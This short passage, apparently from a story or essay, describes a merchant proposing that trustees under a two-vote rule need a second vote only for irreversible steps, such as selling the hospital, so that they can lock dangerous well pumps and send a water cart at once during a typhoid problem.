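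Under the two-vote rule, people in the streets with bad wells would go on catching typhoid until 1916. The merchant could reduce that harm by requiring the trustees to wait for a second vote only on steps that a later board couldn't reverse. They could then lock the worst pumps and send round a water cart the same week, and would need the second vote only to sell the hospital.
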